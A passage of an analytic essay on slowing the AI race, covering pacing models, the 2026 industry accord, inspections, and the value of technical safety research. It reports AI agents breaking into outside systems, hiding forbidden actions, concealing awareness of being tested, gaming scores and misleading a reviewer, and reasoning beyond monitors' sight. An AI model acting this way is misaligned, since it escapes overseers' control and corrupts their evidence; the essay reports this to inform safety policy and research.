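How each company would act alone depends on α and β separately. The table assumes that a company's own progress raises its profits by 10% a year at full speed and its rival's progress lowers them by 4%.

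| Yearly hazard | Both race | Both pace | One races in secret for good while the other paces | What can last if each sees the other's progress at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 20.0 | 14.3 | 33.3 | Only racing |
| 3.5% | 13.3 | 14.3 | 18.2 | Racing or pacing |
| 6% | 10.0 | 14.3 | 12.5 | Only pacing |

Below 3%, either company would break a pacing agreement, because it would do better by racing even if its rival raced too. Above 5%, a company that is slightly ahead does better by slowing to the safe pace, even if its rival keeps racing. It gives up half of the 10% growth from its own progress but avoids the hazard while it stays ahead. Between 3% and 5%, either a race or a joint slowdown can last.

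Faster safety research makes pacing easier to sustain, because the companies give up less growth by waiting for it. If safety knowledge advanced at 80% of top speed instead of 50%, the two thresholds would fall from 3% to 1.2% and from 5% to 2%.

### Why a shared preference is not enough

At a hazard of 3.5%, both companies would rather pace together than race together. But if one expects the other to race whatever happens, it does best to race too. Slowing down would cost it profits and, once its rival drew ahead, would not make the world safer. A joint slowdown therefore requires each company to believe that the other will reciprocate if it slows down.

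A company also has to find out quickly when the other cheats. If companies see each other's progress at once, the threat of a race is enough to keep both at the safe pace whenever both prefer pacing. Cheating gives no head start, so it only turns 14.3 into 13.3. But real developers use models internally for weeks or months before anybody outside sees them. A company that races in secret during that time builds a lead, which it keeps after its rival notices and starts racing too.

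Fudenberg and Koh calculate the longest delay that pacing can survive. In the example, it is about four years at a hazard of 3.5% but only nine months at 3.1%, where the companies barely prefer pacing. Profits in the example grow far more slowly than those of AI companies. If every yearly rate were ten times as high, including the hazard and the discount rate, the companies could tolerate only a tenth of the delay, or about five months in the first case and less than one month in the second.

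With any delay, racing remains possible at every level of danger, even at 6%. Two equally advanced companies can keep racing even though both would be better off pacing and neither would gain by cheating on an agreement. This is because a company that slows down alone does not stop its rival from advancing the frontier.

All of this assumes that safety knowledge has kept up so far. If the companies are already ahead of it, they have to stop and wait for it to catch up while the danger continues. The two companies will wait at most about 13 months at a hazard of 3.5%, and nearly five years at 6%. If safety research needs longer than that, they prefer to race on. Amodei and Lifland disagree over whether safety work needs an extra year or two or much longer. The longer it takes, the less reason developers will have to wait voluntarily, and the more they will need a rule with penalties.

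In the model, both companies also have the same estimate of the hazard. If one thinks it is 1% and the other thinks it is 6%, the first will race, and only evidence about the danger might change its mind, not inspection. On the other hand, Fudenberg and Koh assume that the companies care only about their own profits. Companies that also cared about everyone else's losses would pace at a lower hazard.

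### Whether rivals should see each other's progress

This case for openness seems to contradict *Racing to the Precipice*, where letting two teams see each other's capabilities raised the chance of disaster from 50% to 67%. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager re-examined that result in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (2024) and found that information about rivals increases the danger only when the race is highly decisive, meaning that a small advantage almost guarantees victory.

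In a simplified model, two teams know they are level and consider losing as bad as a disaster. If cutting safety by one percentage point raises a team's chance of winning by k percentage points, each team chooses a safety level of 1/(2k), where 1 means full precautions. Both therefore take full precautions when k is 0.5, but choose a safety level of only 25% when k is 2. In *Racing to the Precipice*, the highest score always wins, so between level teams even the smallest cut in safety wins the race, and neither takes any precautions. Secrecy helps there because a team that cannot see its rival's progress does not know whether a shortcut would make the difference. It adds little protection where luck, customers' habits or later models decide much of the outcome.

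The commercial race among American developers does not look highly decisive, since a new leading model typically stays ahead for about three weeks and several companies earn billions at the same time. But a race for a decisive strategic advantage could be highly decisive, so openness is safer now than it would be shortly before one competitor expected to win permanently.

The two models also treat different kinds of information. In *Racing to the Precipice*, teams learn once how capable their rivals are, choose a level of safety and cannot respond to what the others do next. Fudenberg and Koh's companies learn continuously and can retaliate. To maintain a slowdown, rivals mainly need to know whether the others are keeping to the agreed pace. An inspector could confirm that without revealing how capable a model is or how its developer built it, which would avoid setting off a final sprint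 or helping rivals copy the model.

### What the companies promised in September

Amodei published his call for pacing on the weekend of 12 September 2026. Martin reports that the leaders of the other three top American developers, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, agreed with him within 24 hours. By publicly supporting pacing, the four rivals have at least begun to form the expectations it requires. But their endorsements are not binding, because they named no speed, no date and no consequence for a company that did not slow down. Anthropic later announced a waiting period and a postponed training run, but these commitments apply only to Anthropic.

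The most concrete promise was to embed evaluators in the companies, with offices, badges and company laptops, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). Amodei committed Anthropic to this without waiting for anyone else, and Altman called it a "great idea" and said OpenAI would follow. Both commitments depend on the companies' word, since no law requires them to let the evaluators in or let them stay.

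According to Fudenberg and Koh, an evaluator who tracks internal research and reveals its progress lets rivals respond sooner, so pacing can hold in more cases. But Amodei's evaluators would mainly check whether a company's safety practices work as described. To support a slowdown, they would also have to check how fast the company is moving and be free to tell its rivals or the government.

METR's study of Anthropic produced the best available estimate of how much AI speeds up the company's work, but Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence. Redaction would matter less for a slowdown if the evaluator could still publish a clear verdict on whether the company had kept to a limit. The limit would have to be easy to state, such as a waiting period. An estimate that work is going twice as fast as before is too uncertain to support an accusation that a company broke a limit.

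### The White House accord

President Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. The accord is about today's frontier models. Its name is misleading because Trump ordered federal agencies that same day to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence".

Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists the signatories: Sundar Pichai for Google, Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for the chip maker Nvidia. Each company is to set up four layers of control:

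1. **Internal controls** that monitor what models can do and how well they are aligned, both in training and in use. They cover cyberattacks, biological and chemical threats, and models that enter other systems in unintended ways.
2. **An internal team** that checks whether those controls work and whether the company fixes the problems it finds.
3. **An outside auditor** who assesses the controls independently.
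4. **An independent committee of the board** that receives reports from the other three and oversees repairs.

The accord creates no new legal duties, sets no penalties, and doesn't limit how fast anyone develops AI. Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the companies' "self-policing". Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Amodei called the accord only "a start", while David Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety.

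The outside auditor and the board committee are probably the most valuable parts of the accord. Basu notes that on the day of the signing, the New York Times reported that OpenAI's leaders had dismissed internal safety warnings some months before the company's models started breaking into other systems. If that is right, OpenAI had people who saw the problem but no one with the power to make executives act. An auditor who reports to independent directors could supply some of that power. But the accord does not require companies to publish the auditors' findings, so rivals and the public may learn nothing from them.

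The accord had no dates for two months. Then the White House task force that oversees it, the Super Intelligence Force, adopted its charter at a meeting on 15 October and gave itself 120 days, until mid-February 2027, to settle how the government should handle AI. It also began to plan a system for companies to report breaches, hacks and other incidents. Its leaders warned that they would not tolerate "delayed notification" or "inadequate corrective action" (Stan 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). The task force did not discuss any new laws or rules at the meeting, so it is unclear what it could do to a company that ignored the warning.

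On 3 December the companies agreed to the first deadlines. Each is to form its internal team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls by 31 December, and to have minimum standards for those controls in place by 31 January 2027. The companies also "will aim" to have a board committee review their compliance by then, according to the White House statement in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. In early December the accord had produced a task force and these deadlines, none of which had yet passed.

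An executive order from June is just as weak. It lets companies give national security agencies early access to their models with the strongest hacking abilities but does not let the government approve or block a release, according to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026).

### What audits do to the pace of the race

Gan applies the model of three racing developers to the accord and finds that the accord would not slow them. Each developer could still choose how much computing power to devote to capability research, so each would gain as much as before from speeding up. Making the four layers compulsory by law would not change that incentive.

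Audits could still reduce the risk by improving safety work, but developers would undo part of the benefit by speeding up. If audits made safety research 25% more productive and developers kept their speed, the probability of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 63%. In the model, developers respond to the lower danger by raising capability research from 50% to 61% of their computing power, so the probability falls only to 66%. For larger improvements, too, speeding up cancels between a quarter and a third of the gain. On these numbers, the audits are still worth having because most of the gain remains.

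Gan's model leaves out how well the audits work and what they might make possible later. A slowdown needs people inside each company whom its rivals trust, and the accord creates posts for such people before anyone has agreed to limit the pace of development. A later agreement could have these auditors monitor pace as well if they gain access to records of training runs and internal use, but it would have to start again if they review only policies and paperwork.

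### Competition law

American law normally forbids competitors to agree to produce less, and a joint slowdown could look like such an agreement. The legal risk depends on what the companies agree to do. Gan cites guidance from the Department of Justice under the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, a law that protects some joint research and standard-setting. Courts judge qualifying projects by a "rule of reason", weighing the harm to competition against the benefits instead of condemning the agreement outright. A shared standard for testing models fits this category fairly well, a shared cap on research fits less well, and an agreement on prices or sales does not fit at all.

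The law firm Crowell & Moring has warned that even the accord could raise competition concerns, because it commits the companies to meet regularly to set standards.

It is hard to judge in advance how a slowdown would affect customers, because developers would have more computing power to serve them with existing AI models, but better ones would arrive later. Gan's model does not include prices or demand, so it cannot show whether customers would gain or lose.

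Altman said in September that OpenAI did not need to wait for legislation or an exemption before addressing safety. That is true of anything a company can do alone, such as admitting evaluators or testing for longer. A promise among rivals to train more slowly is different, because the companies would be agreeing to hold back what they compete on. Fear of a lawsuit is a respectable reason not to make that promise, and a company that simply does not want to make it can give the same reason.

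Congress could remove the antitrust obstacle by exempting narrow safety agreements or by setting the limit itself. A legal limit would be simpler, because companies would be obeying the law rather than conspiring with their rivals. It would also bind companies that would not join a voluntary deal. An exemption would only permit cooperation, and Sacks already objects that it would let the companies form a cartel.

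### The bills before Congress

Congress has not yet passed either kind of law. Under Anthropic's leaked draft, the government could block a model only by persuading a court that a catastrophe was imminent, and outside evaluators would not need a licence, according to The Next Web's October article *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*. Safety advocates considered the draft weaker than the main bill before Congress. Anthropic promised to rewrite the part that would have overridden state laws.

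A power to block a model in an emergency is useful, but it is poorly suited to controlling the pace of development. It applies to one developer at a time, after that developer has built something dangerous, and a court needs evidence that may come too late. The waiting period and capability thresholds that Amodei proposed in November would affect every developer's plans in advance. The accord says only that it "may make sense" to turn its measures into law over time.

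### Washington and Beijing

An American law could bind all four leading American developers, but developers in China could continue. According to ABC News, Amodei's September essay ranks possible agreements with China by difficulty. The easiest would ban a few obviously dangerous uses of AI, such as making biological weapons. A harder one would have both countries test models before release, perhaps through a global standards body. The hardest would limit the speed of recursive self-improvement.

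Amodei argues that a country would lose little strategic advantage by going from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast", and that doing so could make everyone much safer. He compares this to the Cold War treaties that capped missiles but left each side able to deter the other. The comparison works only if the slower pace preserves the balance. Two countries that slow down equally keep their relative positions, but, as Aschenbrenner objected, a country that secretly speeds up could overtake the other.

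The two governments have so far agreed on much less. After a summit in September 2026, the United States announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said afterwards that they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, and according to the Chinese account, AI should stay "always under human control", as Catherine Thorbecke writes in *The AI arms race has a new front*. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had also agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America noted that no written statement from the talks mentioned this.

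The incident channel could matter more than it seems to. If a swarm of American agents broke into Chinese systems, as OpenAI's broke into Hugging Face, Beijing would have to decide quickly whether it was facing an accident or an attack. A working channel would make a wrong guess less likely. It would also give each government evidence about the hazard from the other's reports of its own failures, which the other has no interest in exaggerating. But the channel wouldn't show either government how fast the other is developing AI, and either could choose not to use it.

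China dismissed the September calls for a slowdown as fearmongering, but that does not rule out a deal. Beijing has shown more interest in keeping AI under human control, which it can endorse without accepting second place in the race. A ban on specific dangerous uses of AI looks achievable on this evidence, but a limit on the pace of development would require each government to let the other inspect its most valuable industry.

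### What inspectors could check

Inspectors can check physical things far more easily than ideas.

| What a deal might limit | How inspectors could check it | What could escape them |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced chips | Factory and sales records, followed by counts on site | Smuggled chips, and chips sold before the counting began |
| Data centres | Satellite images, electricity use and visits | Small or disguised sites |
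| Large training runs | Records of the run, parts of which inspectors repeat | Runs on chips nobody has registered |
| Use of models in AI research | Evaluators working inside the company | Most of it, if inspectors have to stay outside |
| New algorithms | Interviews and whistleblowers | Nearly all of them, since an idea fits into a conversation |

The largest data centres are hard to hide because they need so much land, power and cooling. What happens inside is a harder problem, since the same chips can serve customers or train the next model. Yonadav Shavit proposed a solution in the 2023 paper *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?*, named after an AI model:

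1. Software built into each chip occasionally saves a snapshot of the model in its memory, in a form that an inspector can later retrieve.
2. The developer keeps enough information about each training run to prove how it produced the model in the snapshot.
3. Inspectors compare the two and can repeat short stretches of the training to catch a false record.
4. Governments track the supply of chips, so that nobody can collect a large number outside the system.

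Both countries would have to trust the software on the chips, and China increasingly makes its own chips. The method is also better suited to limiting large training runs than to limiting progress in general. Developers now get much of their improvement from training after the large pretraining run and from letting models reason for longer, and they can do some of that work in smaller pieces.

Better algorithms weaken every limit based on chips. The AI Futures Project thinks governments could trace 98.5% of existing chips. Even then, a hidden project with the other 1.5% could do what the whole stock can do today if its algorithms were about 67 times as efficient as today's. The computing power needed for a given capability has been falling by a factor of 3.5 to 10 a year, and at that pace that gain would take roughly two to three and a half years. A deal that restricted experiments would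 slow algorithmic progress, perhaps greatly, but governments would still have to lower the permitted amount of computing power over time or find some way to limit research.

Inspections need to be more frequent when competitors are closer together. If everyone has agreed to move at half speed, a developer that secretly moves at full speed gains half a month for every month it goes undetected. American developers typically match a new leading model in 23 days, and a cheater could gain that much in about six weeks. A Chinese developer seven months behind would need 14 months to catch up, if it copied nothing. Yearly inspections might therefore catch a Chinese violation in time, but they would be nearly useless between American companies, which would need evaluators on site. Both catch-up times would shrink if AI took over more of the research, because a cheater could then make much more progress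 each month.

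## Whether technical safety work reduces risk during a race

Laws and inspections are meant to slow the race, while technical safety researchers try to make it less dangerous at any speed by finding better ways to train, test and monitor AI models. Even a method that works may not help much. A hurried developer may not adopt it, or may adopt it and then go faster because the danger seems smaller.

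### How much of the safety gain is lost to speed

In Gan's model of three racing developers, raising each one's safety research from 5% to 25% of its computing power cuts the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 53.6%. The developers also raise capability research from 50% to 75% of their computing power, which leaves none for customers. Gan's formulas imply that the probability of catastrophe would have fallen to about 46% if the developers had not sped up.

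Better methods have a similar effect to more computing power. The table shows what happens when the same safety research produces more protection.

| Productivity of safety research | Catastrophe probability at the old speed | Capability research after developers respond | Catastrophe probability after they respond | Share of the gain given back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As assumed | 75% | 50% | 75% | none |
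| 1.25 times | 63% | 61% | 66% | 26% |
| 1.5 times | 51% | 78% | 59% | 34% |
| 2 times | 32% | 95% | 44% | 29% |

Each developer weighs what it gains by finishing a month earlier against the danger that another month of safety research would remove. Better safety research gives developers a reason to wait, because each month removes a larger share of the remaining danger, but it also gives them a reason to hurry, because less danger remains. These effects almost cancel near Gan's starting point, but with larger improvements the reason to hurry is stronger. Worse safety research can also make developers hurry. If it is a quarter less productive than Gan assumes, waiting achieves so little that they race as fast as they can, and the probability of catastrophe rises to 89%.

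Real developers might offset more or less of the safety gain than the model's developers do. The model fixes the share of computing power they spend on safety, but a real company might cut its own safety budget once someone else had made its models safer. On the other hand, real developers need revenue from customers, whom the model's developers can turn away during the takeoff without losing anything. In the last row, the model's developers also reach a limit of 95% of their computing power, because safety research uses the rest.

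In the model, technical safety work reduces risk more when developers race than when they follow the best common rule. Raising the safety share to 25% lowers the probability of catastrophe by 21 percentage points in a race, but by less than two points under that rule, where the probability is already only about 6%. Even with the larger safety share, a race remains far more dangerous than a common rule.

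### The dispute over human feedback

The best-known case of safety research that may have sped up the race is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare a model's answers, a second model learns to predict which answers they prefer, and developers train the first model to produce answers that score well. Paul Christiano worked on the method at OpenAI from 2017, hoping it would lead to ways of training AI on tasks that people cannot easily judge. RLHF also helped turn language models into chatbots that people would pay for, such as ChatGPT, which reached an estimated 100 million monthly users within two months of its release in November 2022.

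*Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (Christiano, 2023) argues that this research did more good than harm. Christiano reasons that researchers can hardly study the harder problems of alignment until somebody has tried the basic solution and seen how it fails, and that more ambitious proposals, such as having AI systems debate each other in front of a human judge, use many of the same techniques. He also thinks that companies would have found other ways to make chatbots useful, and that holding RLHF back would have led people to underestimate AI for longer and then react more abruptly.

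Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, replied that ChatGPT had set off an arms race between Google and Microsoft. He estimated that ChatGPT's effect was equivalent to $10 billion of extra investment in AI, and he credited most of its success to RLHF. Christiano thought RLHF had made only a modest difference. He attributed ChatGPT's success to its ease of use and to people not having noticed how good language models had become.

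Habryka and Christiano disagreed less about the size of the effect than it first seemed. Habryka estimated an increase of $10 billion, out of total AI investment of $200 billion to $500 billion, and Christiano accepted that this was plausible. Christiano estimated that ChatGPT's release had brought AGI forward by one to four weeks. Habryka expected a larger effect because he thought this money would do three to five times as much to hasten AGI as other spending on AI.

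Habryka later saw Microsoft's Bing chatbot, Sydney, as some evidence for his view. Sydney was aggressive towards users, and he called it "economically unviable". Microsoft had apparently trained it without RLHF, though this was an outsider's guess. If the guess was correct, RLHF mattered a great deal commercially.

Another reader objected that if companies would have developed RLHF anyway, safety researchers achieved nothing by doing it first, and if companies would not have, the researchers are to blame for the acceleration. Christiano answered that doing something sooner and differently matters even if it would have happened eventually, and that a harmful side effect has to be weighed against the benefits.

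Gan's model gives a rough idea of that balance. In it, a month of safety research lowers all later danger by about 8%, so losing one to four weeks means giving up a reduction of 2% to 8%. RLHF would have had to remove at least that share of the total danger to justify the acceleration. The true threshold is probably lower, since people learned less from a week of safety research on the weak models of 2022 than they will from a week during a takeoff. It would be higher if Habryka is right about the money.

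Nobody knows whether RLHF cleared that threshold. It clearly reduces rude, false and dangerous answers that people can recognise. But Christiano accepts that some bad behaviour looks fine to the people judging it, and a superintelligence with harmful aims would have a strong reason to behave that way. The companies adopted RLHF because it improved their products, so its success doesn't show that they would adopt a method that only made models safer.

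### What a hurried developer will use

For developers to use it during a race, a method that reduces danger without improving the product has to add little delay or expense. A six-week test could erase an American developer's whole lead, while a misuse filter that adds 1% to the computing bill does not force the developer to choose between safety and its lead.

The method also has to be ready in time. Gan assumes that three quarters of the danger in an 18-month takeoff comes in the second half of the rise in capability, which lasts about three months. A method finished just before those three months could still prevent most of the harm if it worked on models much more capable than those its inventors had studied, but one finished three months later would be useless.

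Safety work reduces risk more when other developers can use it too. In Gan's model, each of three developers creates a third of the danger. If safety research became 25% more productive at one of them and none of them changed speed, the probability of catastrophe would fall from 75% to about 71%. If all three benefited, it would fall to 63%. Publishing a safety method therefore does more good than keeping it private, and a company loses little by publishing one that does not help it sell products.

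Finally, the method should be useful however short the lead is. A plan that requires the leader to stop for a year doesn't help a company that is only a month ahead. Monitoring a model while it works can help any developer, including one that is behind.

These conditions can change which of two methods is better. If speeds stay the same, the share of the total danger that a method removes is

effect where used × share of developers using it × share of the danger still ahead when it is ready.

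Suppose all three developers use an easy-to-adopt monitor that is ready now and removes 20% of the total danger. A deeper method removes 60% of the danger where it is used, but it is ready only halfway through the climb in capability, when three-quarters of the danger is still ahead. It also slows developers down, so only one of the three adopts it. It therefore removes 0.6 × 1/3 × 0.75, or 15%, of the total. If a common rule required all three to use it, it would remove 45%. Researchers who expect such a rule should therefore sometimes choose different projects from those who expect a race.

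### Greenblatt's plans

Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, sorts these situations by political will in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (2025). He adds a Plan E for the case where almost nobody tries. The last column gives his rough estimates of the chance that AI takes over in each case.

| Plan | Who is willing to act | Time or resources for safety | Risk of AI takeover |
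|---|---|---|---|
| A | Major governments, through a strong international agreement | About 10 years | 7% |
| B | The US government, which makes a longer American lead a top priority | 1 to 3 years | 13% |
| C | The leading company, which will spend much of its lead on safety | 2 to 9 months | 20% |
| D | 10 to 30 people inside a company that is mostly not worried | About 3% of computing power, and no delay | 45% |
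| E | Almost nobody | Almost none | 75% |

With ten years, researchers could pursue a full understanding of neural networks or replace today's training methods. If they have one to three years, protecting models from theft becomes unusually valuable, because a thief could end the lead that gives them that time. A company that can pause for only a few months needs to have its experiments and tests ready beforehand, so that it doesn't use half the pause deciding what to study. The small team in Plan D can't delay a release at all, so it needs monitors, tests and changes to training that its colleagues will accept and that don't slow them down.

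Greenblatt thought Plan D was the most likely. Anthropic is somewhere between Plans C and D. Its two-week waiting period and six-week delay show that it is willing to give up some time, but much less than Plan C involves.

The largest fall in the table, 30 points, is between Plan E and Plan D, which differ only by a few dozen people with a little computing power. If that is even roughly right, it counts against Bengio's advice that people who prioritise safety should leave the frontier companies, at least where a company would otherwise have almost nobody doing safety work. But the figures are one researcher's judgement, and such a team achieves little if executives ignore its warnings.

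### Whether AI can do the safety research in time

Many people at the frontier companies hope that AI will do most of the safety research itself. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, tested this with agents built on Claude Opus 4.8. They gave the agents ten known faults to reduce in small open models, including deception, power seeking and sycophancy, which here means agreeing with a user's mistaken belief. For each fault the process ran as follows:

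1. Four agents surveyed the published research.
2. Five others each proposed a training method and wrote a short paper explaining it before seeing any result.
3. A monitor read the code and rejected methods that used test data or copied a stronger model.
4. Each agent trained the small model for about 30 minutes on one chip, and a separate program scored it.
5. The agents shared their results and tried again, for up to 48 hours.

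The best methods reduced all ten faults. They also worked on a test the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times as large. Running an agent cost about $4 an hour, while the human researchers in the study received $150 an hour.

Chen and colleagues compared the agents with 28 researchers who had worked on AI safety for an average of two and a half years. After an average of 6.4 hours, the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven faults for which people had proposed one. The comparison favored the agents, because each researcher had up to eight hours to develop an idea and could not revise it after seeing results, while the agents' best score came from about 150 attempts, some of which were bound to score well by luck. But agents that started from a human idea did no better than agents that chose their own, which suggests that a lack of human direction is not what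 limits progress on problems like these.

The agents reduced the faults but did not remove them. In two runs on sycophancy, the best methods closed 23% and 29% of the gap to a perfect score. When agents worked towards only one test, the improvement did not carry over to others, so this kind of automated research depends on people first building several good tests.

A second experiment was closer to how a frontier developer would use such agents. Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of the slightly more capable Opus 4.8 that had not yet had most of Anthropic's alignment training. After 60 hours, this early version scored 65% on an automated audit of the ten faults, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. That is impressive for about 2,400 training examples. However, Sonnet had been working to raise the score on that same audit, and Chen and colleagues did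 not test whether the gains would last through extensive further training.

Chen and colleagues also caught the agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. Most of these agents resubmitted an unchanged model to try to get a higher score by chance, and some tried to mislead the reviewer about a forbidden plan. None of the methods the study reported used these cheats. An agent trying to sabotage safety research would be harder to catch.

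All of this was possible because a program could score each result within minutes. Judging which research is worth doing is harder. In *TASTE* (2026), Baig, Joren and Benton asked models to choose the better safety proposal in each of 92 pairs. The best model agreed with experts 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and an estimated 77% for human researchers. In November, Sarah Wang reran the test and found two newer models near chance and one below it (*GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE*, 2026). With 92 pairs, luck can easily move a score by five percentage points, so these results don't show that newer models have worse judgement, but they give little reason to think that judgement is improving as quickly as coding.

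Safety research may fall behind capability research even if AI speeds up both. A developer can measure a gain in coding ability within hours, but a dangerous fault may appear only after an agent has worked for days, or may be so new that nobody has written a test for it. Chen and colleagues expect alignment to keep improving, but think this difference may make it improve more slowly than capability. If automation made both kinds of research twice as fast, developers would reach each dangerous level of capability in half the time, with about the same safety knowledge as before. Automation helps most if it speeds up safety research more than capability research, or if developers assign more of their AI workers to safety.

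### The unknown productivity of safety research

Nobody has measured how much a month of safety research reduces risk. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) shows how much depends on that number. Suppose a regulator promises to keep the risk of catastrophe to about 1% a month and, so that a rival cannot catch up, to delay no level of capability by more than 12 months.

Without any protection, the last model of the takeoff would be about 57 times as dangerous as the regulator allows, so safety research would have to halve the danger almost six times. On Gan's assumptions, a developer that used all its computing power for safety would need about 2.9 months for each halving, or 17 months in total. Development would take 18 months at full speed and may be delayed by up to 12 more, for a maximum of 30. The regulator can therefore keep both the danger and the delay within their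 limits only if safety research is at least 57% as productive as Gan assumes. At half the assumed productivity, the safety research would take 34 months even if the developer used all its computing power for it.

Amodei and Lifland's disagreement about how long the safety work will take is in effect a disagreement about this number. Automated researchers could raise it, but Chen and colleagues measured test scores, and nobody knows how much a better score on sycophancy lowers the chance of catastrophe.

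If safety research is as productive as Gan assumes, safety could cost customers only about 4% of the value of the service over five years. A developer could do only safety research for 7.5 months and then follow its usual path to more capable models. Because its computing power quadruples in a year, it could later make the same progress with a smaller share of that power and use some of the rest to serve customers. But a regulator unsure how productive safety research is would have to require more of it as a precaution, so better evidence would save money.

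### The shift in interpretability research

Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside neural networks, spent years aiming for a complete account of how models work. On 3 December, Lindsey (2026) announced in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team now concentrates on work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

One reason is that a complete account has been hard to produce. Another is that people may soon be less able to catch problems by reading what a model writes. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Anthropic also needs to find out why its models have attacked real systems or tried to hide forbidden actions, and the explanation often depends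 on what a model was "thinking" at the time.

A tool from May 2026 shows what the quicker work can achieve. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues trained one copy of a model to describe the model's internal activity in words and another to reconstruct the activity from the description (*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, 2026). The better the reconstruction, the more information about the activity the description must contain. In an audit before the release of Claude Opus 4.6, the tool helped find cases where the model believed it was being tested but did not say so. The team released the code and trained versions for popular open models, so other developers can use the method.

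Anthropic now monitors models in use with systems based on such tools. The tools suit a race well because the developer doesn't have to stop while they run. Lindsey says they are not yet reliable enough to be a main line of defence, and nothing in their training guarantees that a plausible description is true.

A hurried developer could also misuse safety tools. One reader of Christiano's post imagined training a model to score well on a detector that checks its internal activity for signs of truthfulness. The model would then score higher than an equally truthful model that had not been trained against the detector. A company that trains its model until the detector stops raising warnings may therefore end up with a model that is just as dangerous as before.

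Google DeepMind's team had made a similar shift a year earlier, as *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) explains. But if everyone chooses work that pays off within 18 months and governments then agree to a long slowdown, there will be little deeper research to build on.

The longer project may also be easier than Anthropic fears. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata, of the interpretability company Goodfire, argues that researchers misread the early evidence that networks pack unrelated ideas together, and that people can now understand most individual neurons in models with up to trillions of parameters. He calls this a working hypothesis. Researchers would still have to work out what billions of neurons do together, but if he is right, the team turned away from its original goal just as it was becoming practical.

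### How technical work helps competitors slow down

Technical research can also change what competitors believe about the danger. In RAND's example, mutual restraint becomes stable once two countries put the danger at 3 instead of 1. A convincing demonstration that a model will deceive its developers could therefore reduce risk more than a partial fix would. Anthropic's *Frontier Red Team* page describes part of the team's purpose as speeding up coordination on safety "by producing evidence of emerging risks" and building early defences against them.

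Evidence of this kind persuades rivals only if they trust it. China has dismissed American warnings as fearmongering, and a developer that publishes alarming results may seem to be advertising its own models. Experiments on open models are more convincing because Chinese researchers can repeat them. Interpretability could also help after an accident. If AI agents broke into a foreign system, a record of what led them to do it might help show that nobody had ordered an attack.

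Repairing visible faults may increase risk, because it removes warnings that could have persuaded others to slow down. Christiano answers that researchers can still train models without the repairs to study the faults. Scientists who look for the faults can then find them, but politicians and the public mostly see the repaired product.

Faster safety research makes a joint slowdown easier to sustain. But in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, two companies may still race at some levels of danger, even when safety knowledge advances almost as fast as the companies can. To slow down together, they also need a way to check on each other, which is partly a technical problem.

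That problem is harder for some rules than for others, and Gan compares what a regulator would have to observe under several of them. A regulator enforcing a nine-month wait before companies use a new model for research would only need to know which model their researchers used. Enforcing a minimum share of computing power for safety would require telling safety research from capability research, a distinction companies can easily blur. A ceiling on monthly risk is the most direct rule, but outside assessors would have to estimate the danger itself, and today's models increasingly recognise when someone is testing them. Governments could therefore start with a waiting period while researchers work on the measurements a risk ceiling would need.
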